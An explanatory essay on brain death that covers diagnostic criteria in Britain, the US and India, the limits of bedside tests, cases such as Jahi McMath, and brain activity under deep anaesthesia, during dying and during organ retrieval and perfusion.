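Suppose that the woman on the ventilator is there because an artery burst at the base of her brain.

### From injury to brain death

The skull is a rigid box containing brain tissue, blood and fluid. The National Organ and Tissue Transplant Organization's *National Guidelines on Brain Stem Death Certification* (2026), India's first national guidance on the subject, describes how pressure in the skull rises when bleeding or swelling takes up extra room. At first, fluid moves down into the spinal canal and blood drains from the veins, which keeps the pressure fairly steady. Once no more fluid or blood can move out, even a small increase in volume raises the pressure steeply.

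Blood can flow through the brain only while the pressure in the arteries exceeds the pressure inside the skull:

Cerebral perfusion pressure = mean arterial pressure − intracranial pressure

If the woman's mean arterial pressure is 90 mmHg and the pressure in her skull is 10, the difference is 80. If swelling raises the pressure in her skull to 90, the difference is zero and blood stops flowing to her brain. Her brain cells run out of energy, can no longer pump out salts, and take in water. This adds to the swelling, and eventually the tissue dies.

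The pressure also forces the brain downwards. The swollen hemispheres squeeze the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. Finally, the pressure pushes part of the cerebellum through the opening at the base of the skull, crushing the medulla, at the bottom of the brainstem. Adrenaline and blood pressure surge as the brainstem starts to fail, then blood pressure collapses when the centres that control it die. Usually the damage spreads from top to bottom, and the cortex has already lost most or all of its blood supply by the time the medulla fails.

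After a cardiac arrest the order of events is different, because the brain first goes without oxygen and then swells. A bleed within the brainstem differs more, since it can destroy the centres for breathing and arousal without raising the pressure throughout the skull.

### The whole-brain and brainstem standards

The American standard comes from the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981. A person is dead under the act if either their circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem" have irreversibly stopped.

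Britain has no legal definition of death, but its courts accept the medical profession's criteria. In *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death* (2025), the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges defines death as the permanent loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. The code treats permanent loss of brainstem function as enough to cause both. UK doctors diagnose death from loss of brainstem function in about 1,500 patients a year.

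India also uses a brainstem standard, which its parliament adopted in a 1994 law on organ transplants. Practice has varied between hospitals. *Centre asks states to ensure hospitals follow national guidelines for brain death* (Bajeli-Datt, 2026) reports that in October the national government asked the states to make hospitals follow the new guidance.

The two standards differ more in wording than in what doctors check at the bedside. The current American guideline is *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria Consensus Guideline* (Greer, Kirschen and colleagues, 2023). MDedge's *New guidelines for determining brain death released* summarises its requirements as a known catastrophic brain injury and permanent loss of brain function, with coma, no brainstem reflexes and no breathing despite an adequate stimulus to breathe. British and Indian doctors look for the same signs.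 The difference in wording matters mainly for a patient whose brainstem has stopped working but whose cortex has not. Such a patient could be dead by the British definition, but would not have lost all functions of the entire brain.

*Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* criticises the American guideline for replacing "irreversible" with "permanent". A loss of function is permanent in this sense if doctors will not try to reverse it, even if they could. The British code made the same change. The choice of word affects whether a patient counts as dead, but it has little bearing on whether she is experiencing anything now, because a part of the brain that has stopped working contributes nothing to experience, whether or not someone could restart it.

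### Before the tests

Doctors must first know what injured the brain and be satisfied that the injury is severe enough to be permanent. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges requires a brain scan as part of this judgement. It also requires a wait of at least 6 hours after the last reflex or breath, or 24 hours if the brain was deprived of oxygen, as in a cardiac arrest.

They must then rule out reversible causes of the same signs, since hypothermia and some drugs can closely mimic brain death. The woman's temperature must be at least 36°C, and if she has been colder, British doctors wait 24 hours after warming her. Her blood sugar and salts must be within set limits. Doctors can use a nerve stimulator to check that her muscles still work, in case a muscle relaxant or a muscle disease explains her stillness.

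Sedatives are harder to exclude. The National Organ and Tissue Transplant Organization advises waiting five half-lives, after which about 3% of a drug remains. Midazolam has a half-life of up to 3 hours, so the wait can be 15 hours. Diazepam has a half-life of up to 50 hours, so the wait can be more than ten days. Intensive care patients often clear drugs more slowly than this. The British code adds that an injured brain may be unusually sensitive to small amounts, so doctors may need to measure the drug's level in the blood.

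### Testing the brainstem

The examination works through reflexes whose pathways pass through different parts of the brainstem:

| What the doctor does | Part of the brainstem tested | Finding in brain death |
|---|---|---|
| Shines a light into each eye | Midbrain | Pupils do not narrow |
| Touches each cornea | Pons | No blink |
| Runs ice-cold water into each ear for a minute | Pons and midbrain | Eyes do not move |
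| Presses hard above each eye | Pons | No grimace or other brain-driven movement |
| Touches the back of the throat | Medulla | No gag |
| Passes a suction tube down the windpipe | Medulla | No cough |

A single response ends the process, and the patient is not brain dead.

The apnoea test comes last. *Brain death*, a clinical overview, explains that carbon dioxide builds up when a person isn't breathing and makes the fluid around the brain more acidic, which strongly stimulates the breathing centres in the medulla. The doctor gives the woman pure oxygen so that she won't run short, then disconnects the ventilator and watches her chest and abdomen for breathing. British rules forbid doing the test with the ventilator connected because a heartbeat can trigger the machine to deliver a breath that looks like her own.

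Carbon dioxide rises by about 3 mmHg a minute. If the woman starts at 40 mmHg, she will reach 60 in a little under seven minutes. According to *Prospective Evaluation of a Modified Apnea Test in Brain Death Candidates*, many guidelines require at least 60 mmHg, and some also require a rise of 20 above a raised starting level and a blood pH below 7.30. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges sets these conditions for everyone:

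- a starting level of at least 5.3 kPa (40 mmHg)
- at least five minutes without any effort to breathe
- a final level of at least 8.0 kPa (60 mmHg)
- a rise of at least 2.7 kPa (20 mmHg)
- a final pH below 7.3

The Indian guidance is inconsistent about how high carbon dioxide must go during the test. Its testing protocol requires both a level of 60 mmHg and a rise of 20, but other chapters require the rise only in patients whose level is chronically high. Someone who started at 45 would have to reach 65 under the first rule and 60 under the second. The stricter rule is safer because a person can be slow to start breathing after a severe injury.

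British and Indian doctors do the whole set of tests twice. In India, the two sets must be at least six hours apart in adults, and a board of four doctors certifies the result. In Britain, two experienced doctors do the tests together, and they can start the second set as soon as the patient's blood gases have returned to normal.

### When doctors measure blood flow

Some patients cannot have the full examination. An injury may have destroyed an eye, or a patient's blood pressure may fall dangerously when the ventilator is disconnected for the apnoea test. *Brain death* cites a study in which the conditions for a safe apnoea test could not be met in up to 7% of patients. If doctors cannot complete the examination or rule out a lingering drug effect, they add another test, usually for blood flow in the brain. British doctors also add a test if surgeons have removed part of the skull, because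 the brain can then swell outwards without the pressure cutting off its blood supply.

Tests of blood flow to the brain include injecting dye into the arteries, tracking a radioactive tracer, and using ultrasound to see whether blood moves forward or only back and forth. Merck Manuals' *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* lists an EEG showing no cortical activity as an alternative to a scan showing no blood flow, but the British code no longer recommends EEG for this purpose.

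There are good reasons to drop EEG as a test of brain death. It doesn't record the brainstem, and a drug can flatten it, as sevoflurane does at very high doses. But it is the cheapest way to check the cortex directly, and the cortex matters more to whether experience could remain than any of the reflexes in the table.

### Why these patients probably have no experience

The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges states that a patient who meets its criteria has no form of consciousness associated with human life, including the ability to feel or to have subjective experience. The case for this has three steps:

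1. Experience requires a working cortex and thalamus.
2. The cortex and thalamus require arousal from the brainstem.
3. In brain death the arousal has permanently stopped, and in most patients the cortex and thalamus have stopped working too.

Brainstem injuries support the second step, because damage to both sides of the arousal system in the midbrain and pons causes coma. However, coma is a lack of waking and responding, which is weaker evidence that experience is absent than a lack of dreams would be.

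No bedside test directly examines the cells that produce arousal. Doctors test the pupil and corneal reflexes, whose pathways run close to these cells. If an injury has abolished the reflexes, they infer that it has also stopped arousal. The inference is strong when every reflex is absent and a scan shows massive damage.

The examination reveals even less about the cortex. Even if the woman could feel the pressure above her eye, she could not grimace without working nerve cells in the pons. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the pons leaves a fully conscious person able to move only their eyes, or sometimes nothing at all. A patient with a working cortex and a completely destroyed brainstem would fail every test in the table, whether or not she was conscious.

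We have two separate reasons to think the woman with the burst artery no longer experiences anything. Her brainstem no longer supplies arousal, and her cortex has had no blood. Either would probably be enough. If a scan also shows no blood flow anywhere in her brain, her doctors no longer have to infer the state of her cortex from that of her brainstem. Most patients never have such a scan, because the rules don't require one when the examination is complete.

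The most practical worry is that doctors may make mistakes. According to the British code, there have been very rare cases of misdiagnosis in the UK and elsewhere. Cormier, Marinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Determination of Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria in Adults* that variations in practice are widely reported. The argument above applies only when doctors have followed the steps.

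### When only the brainstem is destroyed

One of the two reasons does not apply when a stroke or bleed is confined to the brainstem, because the cortex and thalamus may still have a normal blood supply. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges allows doctors to diagnose death in such a patient but recommends an MRI first to show how far the damage extends. Many of these patients later develop damage higher in the brain, for instance because the injury blocks the flow of cerebrospinal fluid and raises the pressure inside the skull, and they then resemble the typical case.

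The cortex can remain active after a patient meets the clinical criteria for brain death. In *Electroencephalographic Activity After Brain Death* (1987), Madeleine Grigg and colleagues recorded EEG from 56 such patients. Eleven still had some activity, in one case for a week. Two of the eleven, whose injuries were mainly in the brainstem and cerebellum, had patterns resembling sleep.

Animal experiments suggest that a forebrain cut off from the brainstem can sometimes shift between sleep-like and wake-like activity. In the 1930s Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrain of cats and found that the EEG above the cut looked like sleep. In 1960 H. L. Batsel reported that periods of wake-like EEG returned in dogs kept alive for longer after a similar cut. Arousal cells above the brainstem, such as the histamine-releasing cells of the hypothalamus, could have contributed to the recovery.

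None of this shows that the animals or patients experienced anything. But the sleep-like patterns are poor evidence that they didn't, since people woken from non-REM sleep often describe dreams. Any experience that survived would probably be disconnected from the outside world. Signals for touch, hearing and taste reach the cortex through the brainstem, so the patient would have lost those senses. The nerves for sight and smell enter the brain above the brainstem, but she could neither open her eyes nor sniff.

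The British claim that no subjective experience remains is therefore too confident for patients with an active cortex. Experience is unlikely in these patients because they have lost the main source of arousal, but no existing test could rule out a dream. An EEG or a blood flow measurement could at least identify these patients.

### When the hypothalamus still works

The hypothalamus lies just above the brainstem, beneath the thalamus. It controls the hormone that stops the kidneys from losing too much water. Patients who lose this hormone pass large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. Diabetes insipidus is common but not universal in brain death. In *Hypothalamic–Pituitary Function in Brain Death* (2016), Michael Nair-Collins and colleagues reviewed evidence that a substantial proportion of patients continue to regulate water or release other hormones that depend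 on the hypothalamus.

Persisting hormonal functions pose a problem for American law, which requires the loss of all functions of the entire brain. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports that the American Academy of Neurology reaffirmed in 2023 that doctors may declare death even if these functions persist, and argues that this plainly conflicts with the legal definition. Defenders of the Academy's position can reply that hormone control does not matter for death, but the law's wording makes no such exception.

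Hormone control is not itself a sign of experience. The hypothalamus adjusts the body's water during anaesthesia and dreamless sleep, and nobody feels it happening. But living tissue needs blood, so if the woman's hypothalamus is still regulating her water balance, the pressure in her skull did not cut off blood flow everywhere. Her doctors then have less reason to assume that the neighbouring thalamus is dead.

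### Jahi McMath

The case of Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old from Oakland, California, most challenges the usual view. In December 2013 she bled heavily after throat surgery for sleep apnoea, and her heart stopped. Hospital doctors declared her brain dead three days after the operation. Paul Fisher, a court-appointed neurologist, repeated the examination and agreed. She had no reflexes and did not breathe, her EEG was flat, and a tracer scan showed no blood flow in her brain. Her family disputed the diagnosis and moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows families to object to brain death on religious grounds. She lived on a ventilator until June 2018.

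The neurologist Alan Shewmon set out the evidence for consciousness in *The Case of Jahi McMath* (2018) and later articles. An MRI scan nine months after McMath's injury showed severe damage, especially in the brainstem and the white matter, but much of the cortex was still there. It should have broken down if it had received no blood for months. She also went through puberty and menstruated, which requires signals from the hypothalamus. Her family filmed her moving a hand or foot after someone asked her to, and Shewmon concluded from dozens of these videos that she was in a minimally conscious state, responding only some of the time.

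To explain how she could have met the criteria in 2013, he suggested that her blood flow had fallen too low for brain cells to work but not low enough to kill them. A scan might miss flow that low. Some cells could have recovered when the swelling went down.

Shewmon's critics point out that the family chose which videos to share. People with brain death can move because of spinal reflexes, so a video of her moving after a request could be a coincidence picked from many hours of watching. Shewmon examined her in December 2014 and did not see her obey a command. No one repeated the full set of tests for brain death, and Fisher told the court that without them the new evidence did not overturn his diagnosis.

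The MRI is good evidence that blood flow had not stopped completely, or at least not for long, and therefore that a scan showing no flow can be wrong about the whole brain. It doesn't show that the surviving cortex was working. The videos are more direct evidence about consciousness, because a spinal cord cut off from the brain cannot understand speech. If she did move the part of her body that people named, some of her brain was hearing and interpreting the words.

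A simple experiment could have tested this. Someone could have played recorded requests to move one of four body parts, in random order, while judges watched the film without sound and noted which part moved. If she had moved the right part at least 8 times out of 10, the probability of doing so by chance would have been about 1 in 2,400. Without such a test, it is reasonable to doubt both that she was conscious and the confident claim that she was not.

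She is one patient among many thousands, and a child whose brain swelled after a cardiac arrest may differ from an adult with a massive bleed. But few patients stay on a ventilator long enough for anyone to look for a late recovery, so the lack of other cases like hers is weaker evidence than it would be if doctors routinely supported brain-dead patients for months.

### Doubting death and doubting unconsciousness

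Some people who reject brain death as a definition of death do not think the patients can feel anything. Shewmon argued for years that many brain-dead patients were living but permanently unconscious. Their hearts beat, their wounds heal, and pregnant patients have carried a fetus for weeks or months. In his view, a body that does these things is still a living organism, even if a ventilator has to move air in and out of its lungs.

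The clearest example is a boy who developed meningitis at the age of four and lost all signs of brain function. He lived on a ventilator for another 20 years and grew. After his heart stopped, Susan Repertinger and colleagues found that his skull contained a calcified shell with no recognisable brain tissue (*Long Survival Following Bacterial Meningitis-Associated Brain Destruction*, 2006). Anyone who thinks that a growing body is alive has reason to say that he was alive during those years, but he had nothing left with which to have an experience.

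His case also contradicts a claim in the National Organ and Tissue Transplant Organization's guidance that patients who meet the criteria always go into cardiac arrest within hours to days despite full support. Most deteriorate quickly, particularly if doctors withdraw treatment, but some bodies stabilise. How long the heart keeps beating is a poor guide to whether any experience remains.

If Shewmon was right, McMath was conscious despite having met the criteria for brain death. It would then be wrong to call her dead on almost any definition, including the British one, which requires the permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness. Someone who thinks she was unconscious could still believe she was alive, as New Jersey law allowed her family to.

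Evidence about her cortex would bear on whether the woman on the ventilator is suffering, but a survey that finds that doctors or philosophers disagree about whether brain death is death does not by itself give any reason to think she is.

### Movements after brain death

The woman's family may see her move after her doctors declare her dead. The movements listed by the National Organ and Tissue Transplant Organization include the foot withdrawing, the fingers jerking and the head turning slowly. In the Lazarus sign, both arms rise and cross over the chest before falling back to the bed. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges warns that such movements may become more frequent and exaggerated the longer ventilation continues.

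Most movements seen after brain death come from the spinal cord, which lies outside the skull and keeps its blood supply while the heart beats. Its nerve cells can turn a touch or a bend of the neck into a movement of several joints without a signal from the brain. Once the brain no longer restrains them, they may react more strongly than before. If doctors are unsure whether a movement began in the cord, they can look for blood flow in the brain.

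### Blood pressure during organ retrieval

When surgeons cut into a brain-dead donor, the donor's heart rate and blood pressure often rise. In *Hemodynamic Responses in Brain Dead Organ Donor Patients* (1985), Randall Wetzel and colleagues studied ten donors and found that systolic pressure rose by an average of about 30 mmHg after the incision. After such a rise in an ordinary operation, an anaesthetist would suspect that the anaesthetic was too light.

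The spinal cord can produce this response too. Signals from the wound enter the cord and excite nerve cells that tighten blood vessels and make the adrenal glands release adrenaline. In people with a complete injury high in the spinal cord, a full bladder or an injury below the damaged level can raise blood pressure dangerously even though they cannot feel the cause. A rise in a donor's blood pressure is therefore very weak evidence that the donor feels the surgery.

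Sevoflurane or isoflurane often lowers the donor's blood pressure, but this doesn't prove that the donor needed an anaesthetic, because these vapours relax blood vessels and act on the spinal cord as well as the brain. In 1993 Ira Rampil and colleagues removed the forebrains of rats and found that stopping the animals from moving when hurt took about the same concentration of isoflurane as before. So a drug that suppresses a donor's reflexes may not be suppressing any experience.

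### Whether to give donors an anaesthetic

Peter Young and Basil Matta argued for anaesthetising donors in a 2000 editorial, *Anaesthesia for organ donation in the brainstem dead – why bother?* They thought that the movements and changes in blood pressure left enough uncertainty to justify sedation and pain relief. The drugs are cheap, a few hours of anaesthesia cannot harm the donor, and it may reassure staff who find the movements distressing. Anaesthetists already give donors muscle relaxants, which stop the movements but would not relieve pain if a donor could feel it.

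Opponents object that giving the donor an anaesthetic implies doubt about the diagnosis. Families may reasonably ask why a dead person needs one, and some may refuse to donate. If the surgical team seriously believes that the donor might be conscious, it should not remove the organs, even under sedation. Some opponents accept the use of an anaesthetic vapour to control blood pressure, because that purpose doesn't depend on whether the donor is conscious.

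The objection about doubt is strongest when doctors have carried out every test and a scan shows that no blood reaches the brain, because an anaesthetic is then very unlikely to prevent any suffering. It is weaker when the injury is confined to the brainstem and the cortex may still be active. A hypnotic dose is a sensible precaution for that donor, and doctors can truthfully tell the family that it protects against a remote possibility of suffering that bedside tests cannot exclude.

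## Deep anaesthesia, dying and brain death compared

A patient under sevoflurane and a patient declared brain dead can look much the same from the end of the bed. A high enough dose of sevoflurane would even flatten the anaesthetised patient's EEG. The two patients differ in how much blood and fuel reaches the brain, and in what happens when the drug wears off.

| | Surgical anaesthesia | Anaesthesia deep enough to silence the EEG | Brain death |
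|---|---|---|---|
| Blood flow to the brain | Continues | Continues if blood pressure holds up | Usually none, though some can persist |
| Glucose use | Down by about 45% to 70% | Probably half of the waking level or less | None where blood flow has stopped |
| EEG | Slow waves and alpha, sometimes burst suppression | Flat | Usually flat |
| Evoked potentials | Weaker and later in the cortex, nearly normal in the brainstem | Often still present with barbiturates, may vanish from the cortex with vapours | None from the cortex or brainstem |
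| Brainstem reflexes | Weak or absent | Mostly absent, though pupils may still react | All absent |
| Breathing | Weak or absent | Absent | Absent even when carbon dioxide is high |
| Reversibility | Minutes | Minutes for a vapour, days for a large dose of barbiturate | Permanent |

A click in the ear or a shock to the wrist triggers small electrical responses, called evoked potentials, along the pathway to the cortex. These responses can persist when the EEG is flat. In 1985, John Drummond and colleagues still recorded them in patients given more of the barbiturate thiopental than was needed to flatten the EEG. In brain death, a click may still excite the auditory nerve, but the signal goes no further.

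The glucose figures for surgical anaesthesia come from PET scans. Michael Alkire and colleagues found that whole-brain glucose use fell by 55% on propofol (1995) and 46% on isoflurane (1997) in volunteers given just enough to become unresponsive. At about 1 MAC of sevoflurane, Lars Schlünzen and colleagues (2010) found falls of 48% to 71%, depending on the brain region.

Once the EEG is flat, more anaesthetic reduces the brain's energy use little further. When Newberg, Milde and Michenfelder (1983) doubled the isoflurane dose in dogs whose EEG was already silent, the brain's oxygen use did not change. The remaining energy keeps the cells alive. A brain without blood flow lacks the fuel even for this, and the inside of the skull looks empty on a PET scan.

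### A flat EEG in a living brain

A scalp EEG goes flat whenever the cortex stops producing signals large enough to cross the skull. Charpier (2023), in *Between life and death*, compares recordings from inside rat neurons in two conditions that flatten the EEG. In rats whose EEG had gone silent after an injection of the barbiturate pentobarbital, neurons still fired when researchers passed a current into them, and their membranes kept their normal electrical resistance. In rats deprived of oxygen, which unlike the first group were in danger, the resistance dropped within a minute.

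Drugs can abolish the reflexes as well as the EEG. Marlies Ostermann and colleagues described one such case in *Coma mimicking brain death following baclofen overdose* (2000), and doctors have reported others after overdoses of barbiturates and the antidepressant bupropion. Baclofen treats muscle spasms, and people can recover completely from an overdose. Some snake venoms also mimic brain death. They paralyse the muscles, and sometimes fix the pupils, in a person who may be fully awake. An EEG would show that this person's brain was awake, but it would not distinguish the baclofen patient's coma from brain death.

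To prevent such mistakes, doctors usually wait five half-lives of the drug before testing for brain death, but this wait can be too short if they underestimate the half-life, which cold and a failing liver can lengthen. If thiopental has a half-life of 12 hours in a particular patient, five half-lives take two and a half days and leave about 3% of the drug. If the half-life is actually 36 hours, about 31% remains after two and a half days, and five half-lives take seven and a half days. Measuring the drug in the blood removes most of this uncertainty. British test forms have set the limit for thiopental at 5 milligrams per litre.

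If circulation to the brain stopped while the patient was sedated, blood can no longer carry the drug out of the brain tissue, so a blood sample from the arm could contain no sedative while some remained there. But sedatives do not stop blood from entering the skull, so a scan that shows no flow is good evidence of brain death even when doctors cannot be sure about the drugs.

Some intensive care units sedate patients with sevoflurane, using a small device on the breathing tube that catches the exhaled vapour and returns it with the next breath. The drug leaves mainly through the lungs, so kidney or liver failure slows its clearance much less than it slows that of midazolam. A fixed number of half-lives is a poor guide to when sevoflurane has cleared, because most of the vapour leaves within minutes while muscle and fat release the rest over hours.

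A safer procedure would be to remove the device, ventilate with drug-free gas until the end-tidal reading is close to zero, and then allow more time, because the drug concentration falls more slowly in the brain than in the breath. After a 97% fall, a patient who had been on 1% would be at 0.03%. That is a twentieth of MAC-awake at age 40 and very unlikely to abolish any reflex by itself, though an injured brain may be more sensitive. The vapour is seldom the only drug given, and any opioids or injected sedatives from the same week need their own waiting times.

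### Activity beneath the silence

The cortex can be quiet while deeper structures are still active. Kroeger, Florea and Amzica (2013), in *Human Brain Activity Patterns beyond the Isoelectric Line of Extreme Deep Coma*, gave isoflurane to 26 cats and recorded from the cortex and hippocampus simultaneously. At 2% the cats were in burst suppression, and at 3% the EEG was flat. The hippocampus stayed active throughout, though its rhythm slowed from about 16 cycles a second during burst suppression to about 2 at the deepest level. Its waves also grew roughly tenfold, which suggests that more of its neurons were firing together.

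At 4%, activity reappeared on the EEG as large, sharp waves that crossed the cortex less than once a second. Hippocampal neurons fired first in each wave and cortical neurons followed about 43 milliseconds later, so the hippocampus was evidently driving the cortex. The state reversed when the researchers lowered the dose.

The experiment began with a patient in Romania who had been resuscitated after his heart stopped and was having convulsions. On thiopental and two other drugs, his EEG showed sharp waves about nine seconds apart. When doctors withdrew the drugs after six days, the EEG went flat and then changed to burst suppression, the reverse of the order seen in the cats as their anaesthesia deepened. Kroeger and colleagues conclude that he had been in the same state as the cats. This is plausible, but nobody recorded from his hippocampus, and his sharp waves coincided with jerks of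 his body, so they may have been epileptic discharges from a damaged cortex.

A slow, repetitive rhythm in the hippocampus is poor evidence of experience, especially when cortical neurons are silent between the waves. But the cat experiments do show that parts of the brain can be active when the signal at the scalp is flat. This finding has less bearing on the woman with the burst artery, because a hippocampus without blood cannot oscillate. It matters more for a patient who still has some blood flow and may have sedatives in their system.

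### A BIS of 50 after brain death

Monitors can also err by giving a brain-dead patient a score that is normal under anaesthesia. *Unexpected Electroencephalogram Activity in a Brain-Dead Organ Donor* (Afonso, Thedim and colleagues, 2025) describes a 56-year-old woman in Portugal whose heart had stopped. She went about 10 minutes without any circulation and another 40 with very little. Two days later, a 21-channel EEG showed no electrical activity. She then met the clinical criteria for brain death, and a scan showed no blood flow inside her skull. When surgeons came to remove her organs, the anaesthetists attached a BIS monitor, which read about 50, a normal score for a patient under anaesthesia. The score stayed there until the surgeons clamped her aorta and her circulation stopped, then dropped to zero.

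This can happen because the score depends mainly on ratios between frequency bands, which do not change with the overall strength of the signal. Any faint electrical signal at the forehead can therefore produce a middling score if its mix of frequencies resembles that of an anaesthetised brain. The monitor classified only 15% to 25% of this recording as silent, too little to override the ratios.

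Afonso and colleagues suspect that the donor's heartbeat produced the delta activity. Each beat produces an electrical signal, a pulse in the artery at the temple and a slight movement of the body. At 60 to 120 beats a minute, these repeat once or twice a second, which is within the delta band. Muscle activity is an unlikely source because the donor had received a muscle relaxant.

A living cortex would also have gone silent when the circulation stopped, so the sudden drop to zero does not by itself show where the signal came from. The case for an artefact rests on the scan and on a silent EEG recorded about two days before surgery. A full EEG during surgery would have made that case stronger. Other researchers have found a BIS of zero in most brain-dead patients but above 30 in some. A family or nurse who sees a score of 50 cannot conclude from it that the donor is merely anaesthetised,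 and a doctor cannot diagnose brain death from a score of zero.

### As the circulation stops

Most people die because their heart stops, without first meeting the criteria for brain death. They lose consciousness within seconds, as Koch (2023) notes in *Do not go gently into that good night*, and the EEG goes flat soon after. Charpier reproduces the EEG recording of a patient whose heart paused during a test for fainting. The waves slowed, and the EEG was flat about 10 seconds after the last beat. The patient had fainted before that, while the EEG was still active.

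At this stage the neurons have shut down to save energy but are not dying. Their membranes are more strongly polarised than usual, which makes the neurons harder to fire. But sodium and calcium keep leaking in and potassium keeps leaking out, and the pumps that reverse these leaks need fuel. When the fuel runs out, the difference in charge across the membrane collapses in one patch of cortex, and the collapse spreads through the neighbouring tissue as a wave called the terminal spreading depolarisation. Calcium floods into the cells during this wave and begins the damage that eventually kills them.

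Researchers had known of the wave in animals since the 1940s. Dreier, Major and colleagues recorded it in people in *Terminal Spreading Depolarization and Electrical Silence in Death of Human Cerebral Cortex* (2018). Nine patients with devastating brain injuries already had electrodes on or in the cortex when their families and doctors agreed to withdraw life support. In eight, activity stopped at all the electrodes at once as the oxygen in the tissue fell. Thiopental had silenced the ninth patient's cortex hours earlier, another example of a flat EEG in a brain that still had a blood supply.

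| Event | Timing |
|---|---|
| Fainting | Within seconds of the heart stopping |
| Flat EEG | About 10 seconds after the last beat in the fainting patient, 20 to 40 seconds in animals |
| Terminal wave | Typically 3.9 minutes after the final drop in blood flow began (middle half of patients: 2.6 to 6.3) |
| Massive, irreversible injury to the most vulnerable neurons | Within 10 minutes of a complete stop |

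The wave followed the silence by 13 seconds to nearly four and a half minutes in the six patients for whom Dreier and colleagues list the gap. In one patient the wave came first and silenced the cortex as it spread, and the circulation stopped afterwards. These patients' brains were badly injured and lost their blood supply gradually, so the timings may not apply to a healthy person whose heart stops suddenly.

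*Spreading depolarization*, a review from 2026, describes the wave as the last reversible stage before the neurons die. If blood returns soon enough, the cells can recharge and recover. The flat EEG of a person whose heart stopped a minute ago therefore has more in common with that of deep anaesthesia than with that of brain death, although the neurons will die if blood flow is not restored soon.

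### Bursts of fast activity near death

In some patients the brain's activity briefly increases before it stops. Chawla, Akst and colleagues (2009), in *Surges of Electroencephalogram Activity at The Time Of Death*, described seven critically ill patients whose brains had been working normally before doctors withdrew treatment. As each patient lost blood pressure, the score on a depth-of-anaesthesia monitor fell, jumped close to that of a conscious person, and fell again. The researchers had the underlying EEG for only one patient, and it showed fast waves during the jump. They suggested that survivors who describe near-death experiences might be remembering such a burst.

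Seven striking cases can't show how common the bursts are. A follow-up, *Characterization of end-of-life electroencephalographic surges in critically ill patients* (2017), gives a better idea. It covered 35 patients, according to Shaw's *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience* (2024). Nearly half of those who were not brain dead had a burst, and none of the brain-dead patients did. This is some evidence that the bursts come from the brain and that a brain-dead patient's brain can no longer produce them.

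Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023), in *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*, analysed full EEG recordings from four comatose patients who died after doctors removed their ventilators. In two of the four, gamma activity rose within seconds, by a factor of 2 to 391 depending on the brain region and frequency. Gamma waves at the back of the brain, in a region that some researchers link to the content of dreams, also became more closely coordinated with each other and with those at the front. The other two patients showed no rise. The bursts began while the patients' hearts were still beating, so they are evidence about a brain running short of oxygen, not one after death.

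No one knows whether either patient experienced anything, because neither survived to report it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the burst may be a side effect of dying. Both patients had a history of seizures. The team found no seizures in the final hours, but scalp electrodes can miss one in a small or deep area of the brain. Muscle activity and movement also contributed to the recorded burst. Removing the muscle signal from one patient's recording made the burst smaller but did not eliminate it.

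Experiments on brain slices give a stronger reason for doubt. Charpier describes work in which researchers deprived slices of rat cortex of oxygen and saw a barrage of signals between neurons, up to 300 a second, within the first minute. The barrage continued even when a drug prevented the neurons from firing, apparently because lack of oxygen makes their terminals release transmitter directly. If a slice in a dish can produce fast activity this way, fast activity in a dying brain need not mean that the person is seeing or remembering anything. However, slices can't reproduce coordination between distant regions, so they don't explain everything.

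Shaw also argues that fast bursts seem the wrong pattern for a near-death experience, because the hallucinogen DMT can produce much the same experiences while slow waves dominate the EEG. This is less persuasive, because Shaw also cites measurements in which gamma activity rose on DMT and ketamine. Between 10% and 20% of people who survive a cardiac arrest describe a near-death experience, but it could have occurred as they fainted or came round, rather than during a burst. A few seconds of experience during a burst is possible, but the recordings don't show that it is likely.

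### Pig brains four hours after death

In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues in Nenad Sestan's team at Yale showed that brain cells can recover some of their functions long after the ten-minute limit. They collected pigs' heads from a slaughterhouse and, four hours after death, connected the brains to a pump that circulated a blood substitute at body temperature for six hours. The small vessels reopened and responded to drugs, the cells took up glucose and oxygen, and the tissue broke down less than in brains left without the fluid. Neurons in slices cut from the treated brains could still fire.

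The whole brains showed no organised electrical activity, but the fluid contained drugs that dampen firing, so the brains might still have been capable of it. The team added the drugs partly to protect the cells, which can die from overactivity.

The researchers kept an anaesthetic ready and were prepared to cool the brains if organised activity appeared. An anaesthetic would have been the quickest way to end such activity. They did not expect it or aim to revive awareness, but nobody had tried this before, and a pig's brain that regained any experience would have had no body and no way to show distress. The precaution differs from giving an anaesthetic to a brain-dead donor because the team was deliberately restoring the conditions a brain needs to work.

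In 2022 the same laboratory used a similar system on whole pigs an hour after their hearts had stopped. The researchers again found no organised brain activity, but some pigs moved their heads and necks when injected with dye for a scan. The movements may have come from the spinal cord, and they show how hard it would be to judge from behaviour alone what a revived nervous system was doing.

### Restarting circulation in organ donors

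Surgeons now restart the circulation in some human donors within minutes of death. These donors are not brain dead, but their families have agreed to withdraw life support because there is no hope of a meaningful recovery. After the heart stops, doctors wait a few minutes and then declare death. In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), surgeons then connect a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs they intend to transplant. AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement from the American organ procurement organisations, stresses that the patient's own medical team declares death, independently of the people arranging the donation.

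Before starting the pump, the surgeons block blood flow to the brain. They can clamp the aorta in the chest if they want only the abdominal organs, but to perfuse the heart and lungs as well, they clamp the arteries that rise from the aorta to the head. The block is essential because blood that reached the brain at this stage could revive part of it. Dreier and colleagues note that doctors declare this kind of death 2 to 10 minutes after circulation stops, when the terminal wave may have only just passed or may not have begun.

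This seems to have happened. In September 2025 HRSA, the US agency that oversees transplants, told the national transplant network, OPTN, to form a group that could set safety standards (HRSA, 2025). Two months later OPTN warned hospitals that it had verified reports of blood reaching the brain (*Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols*, 2025). It called the events "extremely rare" and gave three possible causes: a clamp that fails, an unusual arrangement of arteries, or small side vessels that bypass the clamp. The network's president repeated and refined the warning the following May (Magee, 2026, *A Message to the OPTN Community*).

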